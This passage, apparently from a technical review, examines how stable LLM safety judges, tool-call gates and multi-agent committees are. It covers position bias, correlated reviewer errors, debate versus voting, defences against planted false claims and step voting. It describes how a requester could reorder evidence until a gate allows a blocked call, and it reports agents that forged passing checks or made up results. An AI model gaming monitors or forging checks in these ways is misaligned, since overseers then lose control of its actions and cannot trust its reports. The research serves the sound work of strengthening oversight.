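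An overseer that gives the same verdict on repeated runs may still change it when its instructions are reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy given to four judges of agent trajectories without changing its content. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond those that changed when the judges were rerun with the same wording. Between 18 and 43% of the changes were on unambiguous cases, so borderline scores can't explain them all.

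### Position bias in current models

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. A judge with no position bias would score 0. Among their 21 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the small Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. A score of 0.192 means one position won 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge on repeats of the same prompt, with a self-agreement of 0.992, so a tester who only repeated prompts would have rated it the best.

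These results may overstate the bias of models that normally reason before answering, because Norman and colleagues switched the reasoning off. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position bias is worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappears when models reason at length first. Lukassen and colleagues also found that position bias has clearly declined over time. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from the 2026 models, beyond those that changed when the comparison was repeated without a swap. The equivalent figures for two models that served as judges in 2024 were 21 and 37.

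The size of the bias still depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test with chat answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test with summaries in which the order affected the model's choice in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary was shown second in 794 of them and whichever was shown first in only one. A low published figure for a model therefore doesn't remove the need to swap the order in one's own test.

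### The same evidence in a different order

A gate usually reads several pieces of evidence, and their order can also affect its verdict. Bounite and Iklassov took 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in conversations from a public benchmark. For each call, they gave a judge model the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and the judge could allow the call, block it or ask the user. They then shuffled these items without changing their content. Most judges saw the original order and ten random ones, but K2-Horizon-375B saw eight random orders and Gemini 3.8 Flash saw six.

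The first two columns of figures show how often a judge's decision on a call changed at least once. The other columns compare two independent evaluations of the same call, first with one random order per evaluation, then with three. With three orders, the gate abstained unless all three gave the same decision.

| Judge | Changed across orders | Changed on identical repeats | Contradictions, one order | Contradictions, three orders | Abstentions, three orders |
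|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 0% | 26% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 2% | 47% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0% | 39% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 0% | 39% | 2% | 57% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on only seven orders, so it had fewer chances to change its decision, but it was still the steadiest judge. On the same seven orders, the other judges changed their decision on 13 to 85% of the calls.

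For the three steadiest judges, every changed verdict switched between allowing and blocking the call, never to or from the middle option of asking. Bounite and Iklassov conclude that the changes aren't confined to borderline cases. That is plausible but not certain, since a judge that rarely asks could also switch between allowing and blocking on a close case.

The party that requests a tool call often assembles the evidence, so it could look for an order that gets the call allowed. For every judge except Gemini 3.8 Flash, 71 to 86% of the calls not allowed with the evidence in its original order were allowed in at least one random order.

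Requiring three matching answers reduces contradictions because two evaluations can then contradict each other only if one unanimously allows the call and the other unanimously blocks it. Suppose a judge allows a call under a share $p$ of the possible orders and blocks it under the rest. Two evaluations contradict each other with probability $2p(1-p)$ if each uses one order, and $2p^3(1-p)^3$ if each uses three. At $p = 0.5$, the probability falls from 50% to 3%, but the gate abstains 75% of the time. Those calls must then be handled another way, such as by human review or automatic refusal. This may be manageable if the gate abstains on 5 to 11% of calls, but at 65% it decides only 35% of calls by itself.

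The method also takes three judge calls per decision. Taking the majority verdict of three also uses three calls, but almost never abstains. For the three steadiest judges, it left contradictions on 2 to 5% of calls. Sorting the evidence and asking once takes only one judge call and stops the requester from choosing the order. However, for 2 to 48% of the calls, depending on the judge, this fixed order led to a different decision than most random orders did. With any of these methods, the gate must keep its orders secret and reuse them when a request is resubmitted, or the requester could keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

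The 98 calls had no labels giving the correct decision, so the experiment measures only consistency. A judge that allowed every call would never contradict itself or abstain.

### When two reviewers miss the same cases

A second reviewer seems to solve the problem of mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe cases, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they always miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. In general, for a miss rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses,

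$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Two studies give an idea of realistic correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table applies these correlations to the two reviewers.

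| Correlation between misses | Unsafe cases that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 2.9% |
| 0.39 (nine models) | 4.5% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 6.0% |
| 1 (same misses) | 10.0% |

The last column is only a rough guide for safety reviews, because the correlations come from other tasks. Some shared "errors" may also be reasonable answers, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct even when people were deeply divided. But grouping the questions by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

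Choosing reviewers from different companies doesn't reliably help. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differ. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A model that judges weaker models therefore overrates them, marking their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

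Forecasting errors are even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, part of this correlation doesn't reflect shared mistakes. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error.

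A less accurate second reviewer can be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Suppose a leading model misses 10% of unsafe cases and a small model misses 35%. With a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about 4.5% of unsafe cases, compared with 6.0% for two leading models. However, the small model may also raise many false alarms.

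Large panels have the same limitation. By the formula for related runs in the previous section, Kohli's nine judges are worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.2$$

independent ones, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three sets of questions, though a tester needs correct answers to find out which judge is best.

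Treating each vote as separate evidence also distorts comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each question once did not.

An overseer that reviews another overseer's verdict may also repeat the first one's mistakes because it reads that verdict. In Hsu and colleagues' chains, agents often copied the score they received. A tester can check for this by giving the second overseer the same cases with and without the first one's verdict. To measure shared misses, the tester needs cases known to be unsafe. If each overseer misses 20 of 200 such cases and both miss the same 12, the joint miss rate is 6%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is then (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.56.

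### Debate against a plain vote

Reviewers could also discuss a case before they decide, in the hope that the better argument wins. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this on seven sets of questions with five copies of a small model. In one version, the copies answered independently and voted. In another, each read the others' answers and revised its own for two to five rounds before the vote.

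| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Most of Qwen's gap comes from one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote reached 99% and two rounds of discussion reached 76%. On the other six sets, Qwen did practically the same with the vote (73.2%) as with two rounds of discussion (73.4%), although five rounds were still worse.

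Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent starts with six votes for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it is 60% confident in the right answer. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three are right, so its expected confidence is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), still 60%. Individual discussions drift towards or away from the truth, but the average confidence does not change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

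The agents' answers become more alike during discussion, which weakens the majority vote. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If all five copy one agent, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Discussion can therefore create shared errors like those that make a panel of similar judges less useful.

The model leaves out the hoped-for benefit of debate, that good arguments persuade more than bad ones. It also doesn't easily explain why Qwen's arithmetic score after three rounds (67%) was below that of a single agent (81%). When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This shows that agents had been finding correct answers and then losing them, but the rule also gives each agent several attempts, and nobody can apply it without knowing the answers. Two practical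 rules, which pulled agents towards the majority, brought the average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

Giving the agents different roles had mixed results. On medical questions, a group with personas such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics problems, a group with personas such as mathematician and lawyer scored 80.3% after two rounds, compared with 93.7% by voting. With a 32-billion-parameter model, discussion and voting were about equal on the two sets tested. The groups in *Who Convinced Whom?* mostly settled on their initial majority's answer, which also suggests that discussion often confirms the result of a vote.

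We can learn little from these experiments about debates in which two agents argue opposite sides and a separate judge decides, because Choi and colleagues' agents were peers answering the same question. On the task closest to oversight, picking the response that people had preferred, every method scored between 44% and 54%, about what guessing would give.

A tester can study a judged debate in the same way as an agent's run. Having the judge reread one saved debate several times shows how much its verdicts vary, and repeating the debate shows how much variation the debaters add. Swapping which side speaks first tests for position bias. The judge should also decide the same cases without a debate, because only that comparison shows whether the debate made its verdicts more accurate or more stable.

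## Changing the design so that differences stay small

A builder whose system is unstable can change what the agents read, what they pass on, how they decide each step and what happens after a mistake. Most of these changes require extra computation, and some also make the agents slower to respond to new information.

### Limiting what agents reread

In the committees that Shimao and colleagues studied, each of the five members reads the latest 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth, before it speaks. An argument that differs between two runs can affect everything the members write over the next three rounds, and those arguments then carry the difference into later rounds.

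The researchers tested whether a shorter memory weakens this process by shortening the memory window in committees of commercial models. Cutting it from 15 arguments to 3 lowered the divergence slope in all four cases tested (health, climate, online speech and AI governance). Cutting it to one argument lowered the slope in both cases tested (immigration and climate). The shorter windows didn't always stop the runs from drifting apart. One likely reason is that the members still receive a table of the committee's current state, so a difference can spread without the arguments.

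A shorter window takes less compute because the prompts are shorter. But Shimao and colleagues did not measure whether it improved the decisions. With five members and a window of three arguments, some members never see some of the arguments, and one they miss might correct a false figure. A lower slope also doesn't guarantee that fewer decisions change.

Passing on only scores is a similar choice. In the chains that judged recall campaigns, agents that passed on only scores transmitted much less of the first agent's shift than agents that passed on reasons.

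### Checking messages between agents

A shorter memory removes true and false statements alike. Xie and colleagues built a layer that tries to remove only the false ones. It sits between the agents and leaves the topology as it is:

1. A small model splits each message into single claims.
2. A second model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims, which also stores where each one came from.
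3. If a claim follows from the record, it passes. If it contradicts the record, the layer holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the layer drops the claim.
4. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the treatment depends on the mode. "Speed" forwards the claim with a warning label. "Balanced" checks it against a knowledge base if it comes from a central agent, and "Strict" checks every such claim.

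The researchers planted one false claim at the start of each run and looked for it in the final output. They used three frameworks, one with agents in a chain, one with a central supervisor, and one in which all agents read each other's output. They either stated the claim plainly or disguised it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The second column of figures in the table averages the published results for the two disguises.

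| Defence | Clean final output, all claims | Clean final output, disguised claims | Tokens per usable clean result | Time per usable clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

In a separate test with no defence, only 2.2% of runs ended clean, and each run used about 7,400 tokens and took about 41 seconds. The overall averages include the bare claim, which rarely spread anyway. Including it makes self-review's average much higher than its result against disguised claims, but raises the averages for the layer's three modes by only a few points. The averages also hide some weaker results, such as the Speed mode keeping only 58% of runs clean with a central supervisor and a claim disguised as company policy.

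Holding messages back was essential. When Xie and colleagues removed only this step, the layer still did all its checking, but just 3.1% of runs ended clean. Two rival defences kept the claim out of the final output in 79% and 76% of runs, but only 11% and 16% of runs gave clean and usable results. Most of their apparent protection came from runs in which the agents never finished their work. The new layer gave clean and usable results in 88 to 93% of runs.

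The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so the layer may do worse where a builder has no good reference to check against. The layer also acts only on errors, so if two runs differ because the agents weighed the same true facts differently, it lets every message through.

### Voting on each small step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps and repeats each step until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. Each vote comes from a separate model call that receives only the current state, so no call reads earlier mistakes and there is no speaking order to vary.

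Suppose a single call is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^k$. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the overall odds of a right result are also $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1. For one step, and for a task of $s$ steps, this gives

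$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$$

The table shows the results for $p = 0.99$ and 1,048,575 steps.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance that the vote on a step goes wrong | Chance of no error in the whole task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
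| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead $k$ by one makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer and adds about one call per step. The necessary lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes exactly 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, finished without a single error at $k = 3$. Its error rate per call was around one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The prompt gave the strategy, and each call only had to make the next move and write down the new position. (A short program could solve the puzzle too, but the researchers wanted to test how reliably models carry out a very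 long plan.)

They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of repairing it. Such answers were wrong more often. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Errors on those steps are hard to correct by voting.

### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one on every step, and that repeated calls don't tend to fail together. An average accuracy of 99% doesn't guarantee either condition. Suppose that on one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The right answer then wins the vote 16% of the time at $k = 4$ and less than 2% of the time at $k = 10$. Raising $k$ makes failure on that step more likely, and one failed step is enough to make the whole task fail.

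*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in a puzzle where two blocks of $n$ checkers swap places along a row. The experiment used OpenAI's o4-mini, gave it the strategy and required a lead of three votes. The model solved 76% of runs at $n = 11$, which takes 143 moves, but only 16% at $n = 12$, which takes 168. It almost never failed on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was leaving out one piece when copying a long row of identical ones, and it recurred across repeated calls.

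Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model more context when the votes on a step disagree. The model writes out the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one, and the vote then uses the answers for the disputed step from these longer outputs. This raised the success rate at $n = 12$ from 16% to 56%, but used 4.4 times as many tokens. It doesn't help if all the first votes agree on a wrong answer, because the longer check then never starts. In two of the hardest settings, they had to draw 70 votes per step to make disagreement likely enough. They also found that the hard steps differed between models, so mixing models might help, but they didn't test this.

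Adding more voters can't remove a shared mistake either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each agent's judgment as a mixture of a common part and a private part. If each agent is right with probability $p$ and the correlation between their judgments is $\rho$, an unlimited number of voters reaches the right majority with probability

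$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. With $p = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the majority is still wrong about 2% of the time. Over 100 such decisions, the chance of at least one wrong majority is nearly 90%.

Step-by-step voting also needs answers that a program can recognise as the same, so it is better suited to carrying out a plan than to making one. A program can check whether two puzzle moves match, but two research plans almost never match word for word. A model could group the plans by meaning, but it would make mistakes too. Meyerson and colleagues leave this kind of work to future research, apart from a promising early trial in which agents also voted on how to split up large multiplications. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that many open-ended tasks have no outside way to verify an answer, which leaves only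 weak signals from the models themselves. Agreement is a poor signal for such tasks because many agents can reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls "confabulation consensus".

### Returning to a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a *rollback* returns the agent to it after a mistake. A rollback only helps if something detects the mistake, the checkpoint comes from before it, and the next attempt goes differently. On a deterministic server, an agent restored with the same seed and inputs repeats its mistake token for token, so the builder has to change the seed or, better, tell the agent what went wrong.

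Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. A rollback to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have followed it again. Claude made these judgments from the records, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

A rollback also can't undo what the agent has done to other systems. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which restored agents could repeat payments that had already gone through. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the receiving service can ignore a duplicate. But a restored agent writes its request again, and if the identifier is computed from the text, a harmless rewording produces a new identifier and the customer pays twice. The control program should therefore assign the identifier and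 keep a list of completed payments outside the checkpoint.

### Using tests and other outside checks

Agents often need help to notice a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents that repaired software overlooked that mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents that worked in a computer terminal usually noticed it but solved only 19% of their tasks. The researchers attribute this gap to failing tests and error messages, which catch what a software agent misses, and to passing tests, which confirm the repair. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the two sets of runs involved different tasks and partly different agents.

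Unlike a second model's opinion, the result of running a test doesn't depend on misconceptions the models share. A proof checker is stricter still, since it rejects any step that doesn't follow. But both check only what someone wrote down, so a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a valid proof can establish the wrong property. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that forged a passing check or made up results, mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic check. The final tests should therefore run where the agent can't edit them.

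Where no test exists, a model may have to read the record of the run. Claude estimated that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, more than any other control. That figure is probably optimistic. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best result was 27% for software and 32% for terminal work. Showing the judge the same evidence in several orders would reveal when its verdict depends on the order, but not whether it has missed the mistake.

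Some other controls rely less on a model's judgment. A fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught the error in 64 of the 95 runs, and checking a belief against the environment before acting on it could have caught it in 41. A rule that agents must record the source of every fact they store was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control. These were mostly runs where an agent had made something up.

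### Differences worth keeping

Variation between runs is useful when something can pick out the good ones. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge whether a run is correct, and used it to choose among several runs of the same task.

| Benchmark | Runs per task | Average success of one run | Success of the run Scout chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
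| SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Choosing among several runs of a task helps only if the runs differ. Scout was trained on terminal and software runs but not on scientific ones, so the 3-point gain on BixBench, a scientific benchmark, is probably the best guide to its value on unfamiliar work. To benefit from these differences, a builder can let agents vary while they look for a solution in a copy of the environment, where mistakes do no harm, and require stability only when the system acts.

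Sensitivity to input also lets a group accept corrections. A committee that no single sentence can sway will ignore a misleading argument, but also the one member who has noticed that a figure is wrong.

### Stable and wrong

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) shows how this can happen with a shared record of 16 entries that should all hold the same value. In each ordinary update, GPT-4.1 mini reads three randomly chosen entries, without access to the original source, and its answer replaces a random entry. The model gave the wrong value in 2 of 96 cases when one of the three entries was wrong, and in 95 of 96 when two were wrong.

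If nearly all the entries are right, such a group is very robust, because later updates soon overwrite a stray mistake. But if 14 of the 16 are wrong and someone looks up the source and corrects an entry, the next updates are likely to change it back in the same way.

Gupta calculated how many corrections in a row it takes to rescue the record if the model always follows the majority and each correction goes to a random entry. After nine corrections, the expected number of wrong entries is

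$$14 \times \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^9 \approx 7.8$$

or just under half. But the group then settles on the right value only 52% of the time, because chance can still tip it back. Reaching 95% takes 23 corrections, partly because random choices often hit the same entry twice. Correcting each of the 16 entries once would fix the whole record, so here a better way of choosing entries is worth more than a larger budget.

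In live runs with GPT-4.1 mini, Gupta allowed 12 corrections in 128 updates. When all 12 came at the start, 11 of 18 runs ended with every entry right and 6 with every entry wrong. When they were spread evenly, only 3 of 18 runs ended with every entry right. The share of wrong entries was on average 26 percentage points lower with early corrections, but this estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

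A tester who only made small changes to a settled record would rate this group as highly stable, whether its value was right or wrong. A builder should therefore report how often harmless changes alter the result together with how often the result is right by an outside standard. In some of the test cases for correctness, a decisive fact should change partway through, so that the right answer changes too.

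Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shorter memory cuts the share of decisions altered by rewordings from 20% to 8%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stays at 90%. The tester then has one member announce in round 5 that a key figure was wrong, which reverses the right answer. The committee with the long memory gets 85% of these cases right, and the one with the short memory gets 55%. Without this second test, the shorter memory would have looked like a clear improvement.
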